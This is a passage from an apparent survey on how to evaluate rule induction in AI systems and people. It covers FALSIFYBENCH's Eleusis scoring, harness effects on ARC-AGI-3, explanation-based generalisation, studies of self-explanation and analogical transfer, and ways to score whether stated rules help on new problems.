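score = (31 − turns taken) − 2 × (wrong guesses)

A player who states the right rule on turn 10 after one wrong guess scores 19, while one who waits until turn 13 and makes no wrong guesses scores 18. Louapre works out when to guess by comparing guessing now with waiting one more turn. If the player's rule has probability *p* of being right, guessing now gains one point with probability *p* and loses two with probability 1 − *p*. Guessing therefore raises the score on average if *p* > 2(1 − *p*), or *p* > 2/3.

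On every turn, each model also had to write down its best current rule and its confidence in that rule. All 12 models were overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence, their rules were often right only about 20% of the time. Most partly compensated by rarely guessing when they reported less than 80% confidence, a stricter threshold than two-thirds.

GPT-5.2 eventually solved 95% of its games and made only 0.28 wrong guesses per game. But once it had the right rule, it waited an average of 3.5 turns before guessing. It scored about 15, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17.0. Someone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was worse than Claude Opus 4.5 at finding rules.

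Louapre had each model's rule from every turn, so he could also calculate what the model would have scored if it had guessed every time without penalty. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose by 3.5 points and GPT-5.2's by more than 4. A designer who wants to know whether a system can find the rule should report this no-penalty score separately, since the original score also measures the system's judgment about when to stop.

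Louapre checked the rules by having a language model translate them into code and comparing them with the target rule in 100 simulated continuations of the game. Continuing from the current position is fairer than starting a new game. Suppose the target is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card is red. Every later card must then be red. Since "only red cards" gives the same results from that point on, the player can't tell the two rules apart, and the check accepts both.

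Players can only try cards they hold, so luck also affects what they can learn. With two standard decks and a hand of 12, about a third of opening hands contain no ace, so players dealt one can't immediately test the rule "only aces". Louapre gave every model the same shuffled decks, which makes comparisons between models fairer but doesn't make the rules equally easy to test.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

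Reasoning models did best in FALSIFYBENCH, but an earlier study, *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025), found that reasoning made models worse at finding rules. It used chess, poker, dice and blackjack with hidden special rules. One chess piece, for instance, moved any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. In the chess task, the models read a transcript of 10 to 12 moves that they hadn't chosen and stated the rules, which GPT-4o then judged.

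Most models scored above 90% on ordinary rules. On one of the special chess rules, models without reasoning training, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored 55% to 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. Their most common error was doing arithmetic with things that aren't quantities, such as card suits.

Jin and colleagues explain this by treating reasoning as a series of corrections to a belief. If *e*<sub>k</sub> is the error that remains after step *k*, then:

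e<sub>k</sub> = (1 − γ<sub>k</sub>α<sub>k</sub>) e<sub>k−1</sub> − γ<sub>k</sub>ε<sub>k</sub>

Here α is how well the step addresses the model's remaining error, γ is how much the model changes its belief in response, and ε is random noise. With γ = 0.5 and no noise, a perfectly aimed step (α = 1) halves the error, and a misdirected step (α = −0.5) increases it by a quarter.

The researchers conclude that error falls as steps are added, reaches a minimum and then rises. The rise depends on a further term in their analysis, for variation in how well the steps are aimed. Under the equation alone, if γ and α stay constant and α is positive, the error from noise levels off, because each useful step also shrinks the noise left by earlier ones.

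Model size may also explain part of the gap. Two of the four reasoning models had 32 billion parameters and a third was Grok-3-Mini, while the models without reasoning training were their developers' large general-purpose ones. Results from FALSIFYBENCH also suggest that size matters, since its small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, did worse than every model without reasoning training. The transcripts may also have fit more than one rule, since a piece might appear only three times. A model reading a transcript can't run another test to decide between rules, as a player in FALSIFYBENCH can.

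Comparing one model at several levels of reasoning effort keeps model size constant. Helff and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini wrote more real rules about trains at higher effort, but also took more shortcuts. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% on interactive games at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. More reasoning therefore seems to help recent large models. Jin and colleagues' results are better evidence that reasoning can go wrong in particular ways than that it generally hurts, because accuracy on some special rules rose by 20% to 40% when they gave the reasoning models a template, worked examples and a limit of 1,000 tokens.

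### ARC-AGI-3

The games that Astra played come from ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the ARC grid puzzles. On each turn, the system receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions. It has to act to find out what the objects are, what the actions do and how to win, and then use what it has learned on later levels.

The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with a baseline from people playing for the first time. For each completed level:

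level score = (human actions / system's actions)<sup>2</sup>

If the baseline is 20 actions and the system takes 40, it scores 25%. An unfinished level scores zero, later levels count for more, and the total can't exceed 100%. As in Eleusis, experimenting can lower the score, so using five actions to test a rule is worthwhile only if the result is likely to save more than five later.

A score of 100% is a demanding standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. A player who finished every level with about 44% more actions than the baseline would score 48%.

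ARC Prize keeps some games semi-private to reduce the chance that developers train on them. In its standard set-up, scores on these games rose quickly during 2026. The best model scored 0.51% at the March launch, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

Astra's score on the same games depended on the *harness*, the software that passes observations and actions between the model and the game. At the same level of reasoning effort, Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model saves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations. Perhaps Astra's notes left out part of what it had learned about the games. If so, someone who read only the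 notes would have missed that part.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game from scratch each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising long histories raised the model's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

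In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created ARC, considers such settings fair if they are available to all users and weren't developed for the benchmark. But the headline compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. On the public games, Opus 5 scored 40.7% even with the standard harness.

### Writing a game's rules as a program

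Other harnesses prescribe how the model works. In *Schema*, the model writes the rules of each game as a program. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into two problems. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter, then works out how each action changes them and writes this as code.

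For example, a rule in the program might be that "up" moves a blue square one cell up unless there is a wall in the way. Schema runs the program on the moves made so far and compares its predictions with what happened. If the square once passed through a grey wall, the prediction is wrong and the model has to revise the rule. When the program matches the record, the model can test plans in it without using actions in the real game.

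With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 98.98%. Zeng and colleagues ran games that scored below 80 a second time, with Fable 5 replacing Opus or with Sol at higher effort, and kept the better score. This makes the figures slightly higher than a single run would give, but it can explain only part of Sol's rise from 13.3% with the standard harness.

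In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) tested which parts of this approach matter by comparing four versions of his system, all of which could run code. The first only had to describe the game in words. The second also had to maintain a program of the game, the third also had to simplify that program from time to time, and the fourth also had to make it reproduce every recorded screen exactly.

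The fourth version came first with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at both levels of reasoning effort, though sometimes narrowly and at a much higher cost. With GPT-5.5, the words-only version did better than the one that required a program without the checks. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the words-only version completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. So a strong model can play well without maintaining a program of the rules, although this version still had to write the rules down in some form.

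*VISTA* (He, 2026) reached a perfect score in another way, by letting Claude Opus 5 look back at stored images of earlier screens. *Algebraic World Model*, or AWM (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), reports a score of 99.9%. It uses the same model to write rules in Python and then restate them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The table compares scores on the public games.

| Model | Standard harness | Other harnesses |
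|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% (retained reasoning), 95.4% (Schema) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40.7% | 99.9% (AWM), 100% (VISTA) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 100% (retained reasoning) |

Some of these scores also leave out the actions used to find the rules. In 22 of the 25 games, AWM had first played sessions that did not count toward its score. Its scored games took 7,448 actions, less than half the human baseline of 17,135, but it used 24,604 in total. Its score therefore shows that it could play efficiently once it had learned a game, but is weaker evidence of how efficiently it learned.

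### Why a win does not score the rule

The ARC-AGI-3 score counts levels and actions, so two systems with the same score may have learned different rules or stated none. A system can win a level with a wrong idea of how the game works. Rodionov cites an ARC Prize analysis of 160 records of play by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which found cases where a model completed an early level without learning a rule it could use on later ones.

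What the models wrote also revealed differences that their low scores would have hidden. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus tended to settle on a theory too confidently. In one game, it spent its opening moves clicking on things because it had wrongly concluded that they controlled a timer or some other measure of progress. GPT-5.5 instead had trouble settling on a theory. In another game, it correctly described a mirror effect but then kept considering whether it was playing Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

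When a system writes its rules as a program, a designer can score the program, but comparing it with the record of play is only an extensional check, which tests whether the rules fit the recorded cases. In one game studied by Pan and colleagues, AWM's early rules had passed its checks against all the recorded moves. Pan and colleagues then froze the rules and tested them on random play that led to new screens. The early rules accepted only 67% to 70% of the valid moves, while the fewer, more general rules that AWM later reorganised them into accepted more than 99%.

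A rule that allowed anything would accept every valid move, so the researchers also tested whether AWM's rules could reject invalid ones. In a different game, they altered a click to change 110 or 146 cells instead of 38. AWM's rules for the original version rejected all 4,031 altered moves.

They also tested the rules by making two levels of another game impossible to win. They set each level's budget just below the minimum needed to win, so a system had to work out that minimum to show that the level was impossible. GPT-6 Astra correctly concluded that one level was impossible but gave the minimum as 22 instead of 19, so its account of the game had missed a way to win with less. AWM gave the correct minimum in four of its six runs on the two levels. In the other two, it produced a valid proof from incorrect rules, then corrected the rules after the researchers told it that the level could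 be won with less.

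## Drawing a general rule from a single question

A system playing an ARC-AGI-3 game can test its rules with hundreds of actions. At the other extreme, a designer can give a system one question and its answer, then ask which general rules they support.

One case is weak statistical evidence. In Tenenbaum's number game, 16 alone fits "powers of two", "even numbers" and many other rules. Yet people often generalise from one case with good reason, because their background knowledge can make up for the missing cases. A cook who finds that a plastic spoon has melted in a hot pan already knows that heat softens plastic, so the cook can tell from that one spoon that the heat mattered and the colour didn't.

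### Explanation-based generalisation

Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure for computers. The program starts with a definition of a concept, one example of it, a *domain theory* (a set of rules and facts about the subject), and a list of the terms its final rule may use.

In one of their examples, the concept is "safe to stack". By definition, it is safe to stack one object on another if the lower one isn't fragile or if the upper one is lighter. The example is a red box on a blue end table. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, and both objects have owners. According to the domain theory, weight is volume times density, and an end table weighs 5 by default. The final rule may use only features that are easy to check, such as volume, and simple comparisons such as "less than". The program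 then reasons as follows:

1. It proves that the example fits the definition. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and the table weighs 5, so the box is lighter and is safe to stack on the table.
2. It drops every detail that the proof didn't use, including the colours and the owners.
3. It works backwards through the proof to see how far the remaining details could vary. The volume and density matter only because their product is less than 5, so any other values with a product below 5 would do as well.

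The result is a general rule:

If *x* has volume *v* and density *d*, *v* × *d* < 5, and *y* is an end table, then *x* is safe to stack on *y*.

The number 5 stays in the rule because it comes from the default weight of end tables. Some earlier programs generalised by replacing every constant in the proof with a variable, which works for some examples but not for this one. A program that looked only for similarities among examples would also have had trouble because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, it would have had to consider vast numbers of simpler but irrelevant features before it reached the product of volume and density.

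The rule is narrower than the concept, since it applies only to end tables. It also doesn't cover a heavy box on a solid floor, because the proof relied on the box being lighter than the table, not on the table being sturdy. But the same proof contains a broader rule, that anything lighter than the object below it is safe to stack. The program can produce a more or less general rule depending on where in the proof it stops.

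### When the theory is wrong, or already contains the rule

A rule that follows from a theory can be wrong if the theory is wrong. By the definition above, a box weighing 4.9 is safe on even the most fragile end table, which is hard to believe. The theory can also be inconsistent. If an end table has a volume of 30 and a density of 0.1, it weighs 3 by one rule and 5 by the other, so a box weighing 4 is both heavier and lighter than the table.

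Many subjects have no adequate theory. For example, nobody can prove from economic theory that a particular share had to double in price. In other subjects, the theory is complete but too hard to use. The rules of chess determine whether a given opening move is good, but nobody can work through the proof. Mitchell and colleagues accept that most real problems are like this, but reply that an incomplete theory can still suggest which details to keep. It may suggest that a company's cash is relevant to its share price and that its president's middle initial isn't. The resulting rule is a reasonable guess that needs to be tested on more cases.

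A different objection is that the program learns nothing, because its rule already followed from the theory. Mitchell and colleagues agree that it followed, but call the objection somewhat misleading. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess knows the best strategy in principle, but still has almost everything to learn about playing. Mitchell and colleagues also require the rule to be in a usable form. Otherwise, the program could return the definition it started with. This requirement matters whenever a rule is meant for reuse, as when AI agents store lessons from finished tasks.

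The objection also raises the question of why the program needs an example at all. Mitchell and colleagues answer that in principle it doesn't, but that the example guides its search. A program that tried to derive every possible design for a cup would spend most of its computation on cups that nobody has ever made.

### People who explain examples to themselves

Textbook examples usually list the steps of a solution but not all the reasons for them. In one physics example, a block hangs from a knot where three strings meet. The solution uses the knot as the body on which the forces act, but gives no reason for choosing it over the block. The reason is that all three forces meet at the knot and must cancel out because it is at rest. A student who works this out has a rule for choosing the body in other problems.

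*Self-Explanations*, a study by Chi, Bassok and colleagues from the late 1980s, looked at how much students do this. Eight students worked through chapters of a physics textbook over several weeks. They then talked aloud while studying three worked examples, and afterwards solved 19 problems. The researchers later divided them into a more successful and a less successful half.

| | More successful four | Less successful four |
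|---|---|---|
| Average score on the problems | 82% | 46% |
| Explanations of the physics, per example | 15.9 | 4.3 |
| Minutes spent on each example | 13 | 7.4 |
| Parts of Newton's laws stated beforehand (of 12) | 5.5 | 5.5 |

One successful student explained that it is wise to line up the axes with a slope because then only the weight has to be split into components. Less successful students more often described the diagram in words. The last row of the table suggests that the successful students hadn't simply understood the laws better from the start. But the study had only eight students and grouped them by their results, so it can't show that explaining caused the success. Stronger students may both explain more and solve more.

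Chi and colleagues compared their students with Mitchell's program and concluded that the program has "too much" knowledge. It starts with a complete definition of the concept, whereas the students had an incomplete grasp of Newton's laws and seemed to improve it by explaining the examples. A follow-up, *The Content of Self-Explanations*, also reports that explaining gave students new general knowledge that filled gaps in their understanding. The objection that the rule already followed from the theory therefore applies less to people, who may complete their theory while using it.

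In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) tested whether explaining helps students who might not have done it unprompted. They gave 24 eighth-grade pupils a 101-sentence passage about blood circulation, which was ordinary text rather than a set of worked examples. Fourteen pupils explained each sentence as they read, and the other ten read the passage twice. After reading that the septum divides the heart into two sides, for example, one pupil explained that it is like a wall that keeps the blood from mixing, which the text had not stated.

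The pupils who explained improved by 32 percentage points from the test before the reading to the one after it, and the others improved by 22 points. On the harder questions, which required knowledge that wasn't in the text, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. The pupils who explained took 2 hours 5 minutes on average and the others took 1 hour 6 minutes, although reading the passage twice was supposed to make the study times roughly equal. The extra time may account for some of the difference in gains. The researchers had also asked the first group about the function of parts of the body at 22 places in the text.

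Students might learn as much by reading someone else's explanations as by producing their own. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* notes that the early experiments couldn't rule this out, because they compared explaining with having no explanation. Its preliminary results suggest that students learn less from an instructor's explanations than from their own.

### Broader rules and missed exceptions

Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, tested whether explaining leads people to broader rules, and scored the rules that people stated. They showed 150 people eight robots of two invented types, glorps and drents. Most glorps had square bodies and most drents had round ones, so a rule based on body shape fit six of the eight robots. A rule based on feet fit all eight, since every glorp had pointed feet and every drent had flat ones, but it was hard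 to spot because no two robots had the same feet.

Half the participants explained why each robot might belong to its type, and the other half described each robot. Afterwards, they all said what they thought the difference between the types was.

| | Feet (fits 8 of 8) | Bodies (fits 6 of 8) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained | 26 people | 14 people | 35 people |
| Described | 6 people | 40 people | 29 people |

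Similar numbers of people in each group stated one of the two rules (40 and 46), so explaining mainly affected which rule they found. The people who described the robots mentioned feet more often than those who explained, so explaining didn't work by drawing attention to the feet. The describers tended to name particular shapes, while the explainers used more general terms such as "pointy". The describers also remembered most of the robots better.

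Asking for an explanation might also have hinted that there was a rule to find. In a second experiment, Williams and Lombrozo therefore told all 240 participants that they would later have to classify robots. Of the 120 who explained two of the robots, 48 stated the rule about feet, compared with 16 of the 120 who only thought aloud. The researchers argue that a good explanation shows how a case belongs to a general pattern, so people looking for an explanation will prefer a pattern that covers every case. A later study, *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning*, found that explaining also helps people come up with the right hypothesis.

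Unlike in the stacking example, the participants were looking for a pattern that covered every robot, and such a search can go wrong if no such pattern exists. They couldn't prove that their rule was right, because nobody had a theory of why glorps should have pointed feet.

Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), tested this with ten vehicles of two types. Each vehicle had its own colour and a feature that suited it to a warm or a cold climate, such as "drives on glaciers". For half of the 240 participants, climate always predicted the type. For the others, a random pair of vehicles broke the pattern in each round, so the only reliable method was to remember the colours. In the second group, 52% of those who explained never classified all ten vehicles correctly in 15 rounds, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud.

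In another experiment, 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. When the patterns had exceptions, those who explained made more errors, especially on the exceptions, and they still made more in the fifth and final round. This is consistent with the review *Eliciting explanations* (2016), which reports that a growing number of studies have found that prompts to explain improve some aspects of learning and impair others.

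Whether ignoring exceptions is a mistake depends on the goal. Remembered colours don't help with a new vehicle in a new colour, but a climate rule that holds for eight vehicles in ten would still be a good guide. Williams and colleagues also point out that when observations are noisy, exceptions can make people miss a real pattern.

None of these experiments tested AI systems. Still, a designer who asks a system to explain an answer and then generalise from it should be prepared for overly broad rules and have cases ready that would refute them.

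### One test item in full

This item is an illustration, not part of a real test.

- Question: A cube of freshwater ice floats in a glass of fresh water. After it melts, is the water level higher, lower or the same? (Ignore evaporation and changes in the water's temperature.)
- Answer: The same.

When an ice cube floating in a glass of water melts, the water level stays the same. A floating object pushes aside an amount of liquid that weighs as much as the object. Melting doesn't change the weight of the ice, so the meltwater weighs as much as the water the cube was pushing aside, and it exactly fills the space the cube leaves. This proof works for any size of cube, any shape of glass and any liquid, as long as the cube floats and melts into the same liquid.

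The designer can take acceptable rules of different breadth from this proof:

- Narrow: When floating freshwater ice melts in fresh water, the level stays the same, whatever the size of the ice.
- Middle: When any solid that floats in its own liquid melts, the level stays the same. This also covers gallium, a metal whose solid form floats in its liquid form.
- Broad: A floating object raises the level as much as adding the same weight of the liquid would. This also covers corks and boats, which don't melt.

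The marker can check how broad a stated rule is by seeing which new questions it settles. The narrow rule settles a question about a larger ice cube but not one about gallium. The middle rule settles both, and the broad rule also settles what happens if someone replaces a floating cork with a toy boat of the same weight.

Suppose a system must list up to five general rules that the question supports, and it gives the list below. A statement is relevant if it bears on what happens to the level, and trivial if it rules out almost nothing.

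| Statement | True? | Relevant? | Trivial? | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Floating ice of any size leaves the level of fresh water unchanged when it melts." | Yes | Yes | No | Narrow |
| 2. "A floating object raises the level as much as the same weight of liquid would." | Yes | Yes | No | Broad |
| 3. "Melting ice never changes the water level." | No | Yes | No | Too broad |
| 4. "Ice melts faster in warm water than in cold water." | Yes | No | No | Not scored |
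| 5. "The water level depends on what is in the glass." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not scored |

Statement 3 leaves out the condition that the ice is floating. If ice melts on a rock above a pond, the meltwater runs down and raises the water level. Even floating ice can raise the level slightly when it melts, if it is freshwater ice in salt water, because fresh water takes up more space than the same weight of salt water.

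The marker accepts statements 1 and 2, which are true, relevant and not trivial. They make up two of the system's five statements and match two of the three rules in the answer key, so:

precision = 2/5 = 40%  
recall = 2/3 ≈ 67%

If the marker had checked only for truth, the system would have scored four out of five. A system that listed "Ice is frozen water", "Ice melts when it gets warm enough" and three more platitudes would have scored five. When every statement must also be relevant and not trivial, the platitudes score zero on both measures.

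A more careful system could give statement 1 and stop. Its precision would be 100% and its recall 33%. A common way to combine the two measures is their harmonic mean:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives the cautious system's single safe statement and the list of five the same score, 0.5. The designer can break the tie by making the narrow rule worth 1 point, the middle rule 2 and the broad rule 3. Recall is then 4/6 for the list of five, the same as before, but only 1/6 for the single statement, whose combined score falls to 0.29. A system could also pad its list by stating the narrow rule separately for small cubes, large cubes and round ones. To prevent this, the marker should accept only one statement for each rule in the key.

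These weights don't encourage reckless guesses as long as false statements earn nothing and still count against precision. Without statement 3, the system's precision would have been 50%. A designer more worried about overgeneralisation can also subtract points for each false rule.

A system that gives only the broad rule is harder to score, because the other two rules follow from it. Knowing the broad rule doesn't guarantee seeing what follows from it, since many people who have learned the law of floating bodies still get the ice question wrong. It therefore seems better to ask for rules at several levels and give credit only for those the system states. If a system states a valid rule that isn't in the key, such as the one about fresh ice in salt water, the marker should add that rule to the key and rescore every system.

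The ice question is also a well-known puzzle, so a language model may have read all three rules in training. To test whether a system can derive a rule, the designer can invent a theory, with made-up words for quantities like weight and density, and give it to the system with one solved case. The true rules are the ones that follow from the theory, and a program can check them if the theory is simple enough.

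## Measuring whether a stated rule helps on new problems

Someone who has drawn the broad rule from the ice question should do better on questions about corks and boats. A tester can check by giving the rule to a solver, which may be a person or an AI system, and counting right answers. The rule's *usefulness* is the gain it brings:

usefulness = accuracy on new problems with the rule − accuracy on the same problems without it

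The reader tests used for grading rules measure only how well a reader scores with the rule, not how much the rule improves the score. A reader who already knows that the plural of "life" is "lives" will score well with almost any rule about plurals, but the gain from the rule will be close to zero.

The two conditions should also use the same number of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Suppose a system uses 30,000 tokens to write a rule, and a solver uses 200 tokens to read it for each of 100 problems. The rule then takes 300 + 200 = 500 tokens per problem, so the solver without the rule should get 500 extra tokens for its own reasoning. If the rule is used for 10,000 problems, writing it takes only 3 tokens per problem.

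### A worked example with controls

The numbers in this example are invented. A solver attempts the same 200 new problems under six conditions:

| What the solver receives | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 100 | 50% |
| Extra reasoning that costs as much as the rule | 108 | 54% |
| An irrelevant rule of the same length | 104 | 52% |
| The cases from which the system drew the rule | 120 | 60% |
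| The stated rule | 128 | 64% |
| The target rule | 150 | 75% |

Compared with the problem alone, the stated rule seems to add 14 points. At equal cost it adds 10.

The irrelevant rule shows how much any extra text would have helped. That gain is only 2 points here, but irrelevant text can help a lot. For example, GPT-3's phrase about a friend led a reader to write passive sentences.

The raw cases are a stronger control. The stated rule scores only 4 points higher than the cases it came from, so a solver could already get most of its benefit by reading the cases. The target rule, which shows how much improvement was possible, adds 21 points at equal cost, and the stated rule adds about half of that.

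A second solver should also try the rule. If its accuracy rises only from 60% to 63% with the same resources, much of the rule's benefit may depend on which solver uses it.

Even with 200 problems, these gains are uncertain. Suppose the stated rule fixes 32 answers that were wrong without it at equal compute, and spoils 12 that were right. The net gain is 20 answers, or 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 16 points. If the rule fixes 20 answers that were wrong with the raw cases and spoils 12, the gain is 4 points and the interval runs from about −2 to 10, so the tester couldn't say whether the rule was better than the cases.

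The tester should also choose rules using one set of problems and measure them on another. If a tester tries 20 worthless rules on 50 problems each, and the solver normally gets half of them right, the best-scoring rule will typically appear to add about 13 percentage points by chance.

### People who compared two stories

By the early 1980s, psychologists were studying how stated rules related to success on new problems. They used a puzzle in which a doctor must destroy a stomach tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. At most about 10% of people find it without help.

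Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, had people read two stories with the same kind of solution. In one, a general captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down several roads. In the other, a fire chief has a circle of firefighters all throw buckets of water at a blaze at once. Participants wrote down how the stories were alike, and the researchers graded each description as a good, intermediate or poor *schema* by how much of the shared solution it included. People with better schemas were more likely to solve the tumour problem, both before and after a hint to use the stories.

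A follow-up study, *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989), found a weaker link. Of the 19 people who compared two stories, 12 mentioned at least one element of the solution. Seven of those 12 (58%) solved the problem before the hint, compared with 2 of the other 7 (29%). With so few people, the difference was not statistically significant.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that the schema caused the success, because an attentive person is likely both to write a better description and to solve more problems. Giving a good schema to other people would be a better test. According to Needham and Begg (1991), in an experiment of this kind, people who had read one story rarely used its principle on a new problem unprompted, even when the experimenter had stated the principle for them.

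Catrambone and Holyoak also tested whether comparing the stories helped, by asking only some participants to compare them. Before the hint, 47% of those who compared two stories solved the problem, against 16% of those who read both without comparing them. Once solutions after the hint were included, the totals were 68% and 74%. Comparing therefore seems to have helped people notice that the stories were relevant, but not apply them. In a second experiment, people spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire before seeing the problem. Without a hint, only 11% of those who had compared the stories solved it, and 10% of those who hadn't. The written schemas still predicted who could use the hint. Including solutions after it, 78% of people who had mentioned part of the solution in their schemas solved the problem, against 48% of the rest.

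If a tester puts a rule directly above a new problem, the solver can infer that the rule is relevant, so the test measures only whether the solver can apply it. To test whether the solver also recognises when the rule is relevant, the tester has to put the rule among many others or present it well before the problem.

### Networks that learned to give reasons

An early study of neural networks from DeepMind, *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Santoro, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), found a similar link between reasons and answers. It used puzzles modelled on human IQ tests, in which a property such as size or colour might increase from one panel to the next. The researchers trained some networks to predict both the answer and the reason for it. The reason was the set of relations and attributes that mattered in the puzzle, such as a progression in size.

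Networks that learned to predict reasons generalised better than networks that did not. In the ordinary test, a network chose the right answer 87% of the time when its reason was right and 32% of the time when its reason was wrong, but this gap could arise because easy puzzles make both the reason and the answer easier to find. The comparison between training methods is better evidence, although the reasons also gave the networks extra information about every training puzzle. The comparison shows that learning to predict reasons helped, but it doesn't show that the networks used their reasons when they answered. The networks still did poorly on values outside their training range, such as light colours after training on dark ones.

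### Rules compared with the examples behind them

The simplest alternative to giving a language model a stated rule is giving it the examples the rule came from. *StrategyBench* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on 44 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The selected tasks have objective answers and rules that a model could plausibly infer from a few examples. One model sees three examples and writes a strategy for the whole task. A second model then uses the strategy to answer new questions.

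In the main experiment, the writer was Qwen3-8B and the solver was the smaller Qwen3-4B. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Type of task | Examples | Strategy | Examples, reasoning step by step | Strategy, reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 34.3 | 15.9 | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| Logic | 11.2 | 38.6 | 43.1 | 55.3 |
| Language | 4.4 | 22.1 | 19.4 | 36.1 |
| Spatial | 0.7 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 8.6 |
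| Procedural | 0.8 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 26.0 |
| Induction | 0.6 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 40.9 |

On numerical tasks, replacing the examples with a strategy lowered the solver's score by 18 points. When the solver also reasoned step by step, the strategy raised the score by 12. This is probably because a strategy for arithmetic lists operations to perform, which is little use to a solver that doesn't write out its working. Tan and colleagues similarly conclude that strategies can't replace reasoning about the particular question.

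Some of the other gains may be less impressive than they look. A score below 1% suggests the solver was failing at something basic, such as giving its answer in the required format. A strategy that fixed this would produce a large gain even if it contained little information about the rule.

*Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports different results on tasks from the same collection. On one set, GPT-5 answered 80.3% of questions correctly from examples but 63.0% when it first wrote a rule and then relied on it. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 76.0%. Rules helped on some other tests. On StrategyQA, whose questions require several implicit steps, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 85.5% to 97.9%.

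Both groups also tested Qwen3-4B on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, it scored 11.6% with examples and 15.3% with a strategy. In Wang and colleagues', it scored 35.6% with examples and 27.8% with a strategy. So the strategy seemed to help in the first experiment and hurt in the second. The strategies came from different models, which may explain some of this difference, but the baseline scores with examples differ by more than either effect. A gain over a weak baseline may disappear when someone sets up the baseline better.

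StrategyBench also scores the text of each strategy on whether it avoids repetition and follows the required format. Neither score measures whether the strategy is true, and neither reliably predicted whether it would help. Strategies from Qwen3-14B had the best text scores but led to no more correct answers than those from Qwen3-8B (20.8% and 20.9%). Fine-tuning the model that writes the strategies on good examples raised the share of strategies in the required format from 7% to 62% on familiar kinds of tasks, but accuracy fell slightly.

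### Learning from mistakes

Other systems write rules to improve themselves. *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (Zhang, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called LEAP, in which a model first attempts a few example questions and the researchers deliberately induce some mistakes. The model then compares its mistakes with the correct answers and writes general principles for avoiding such mistakes. For new questions, it receives both the original examples and the principles. LEAP improved the results of GPT-4 and other models of the time on tests of reading, reasoning and mathematics.

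Because LEAP keeps the examples in the prompt, comparing it with examples alone measures what the principles add. But the principles also make the prompt longer and take computation to write, so the comparison is unequal unless the examples-only condition gets a matching amount of extra text and computation.

A principle that helps a model with one question can mislead it on another. *Retrieved In-Context Principles from Previous Mistakes* (2024) warns that giving a model the same principles for every question may cause confusion when some don't apply. In its method, a teacher model groups a student model's mistakes by cause and writes principles for each group. The student then receives some principles for the whole task and others chosen for the particular question. A test of this method therefore also measures how well the principles are chosen, much as the tumour experiments tested whether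 people noticed that a story was relevant.

### Notes that grow, and notes that collapse

AI agents can accumulate lessons over hundreds of tasks. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE), Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) divide this work among three roles. A Generator attempts tasks, a Reflector looks for lessons in the Generator's successes and failures, and a Curator turns the lessons into short entries for a shared playbook. Ordinary code adds the entries, so no language model has to rewrite the whole playbook. Each entry has counters for how often it helped or misled the Generator.

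ACE outperformed strong alternatives by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones. In the main experiments, the same model played all three roles, so a stronger model wasn't passing its knowledge to a weaker one. When ACE learned during the test, it attempted each task before adding any lessons from it, so each problem was still new when ACE attempted it.

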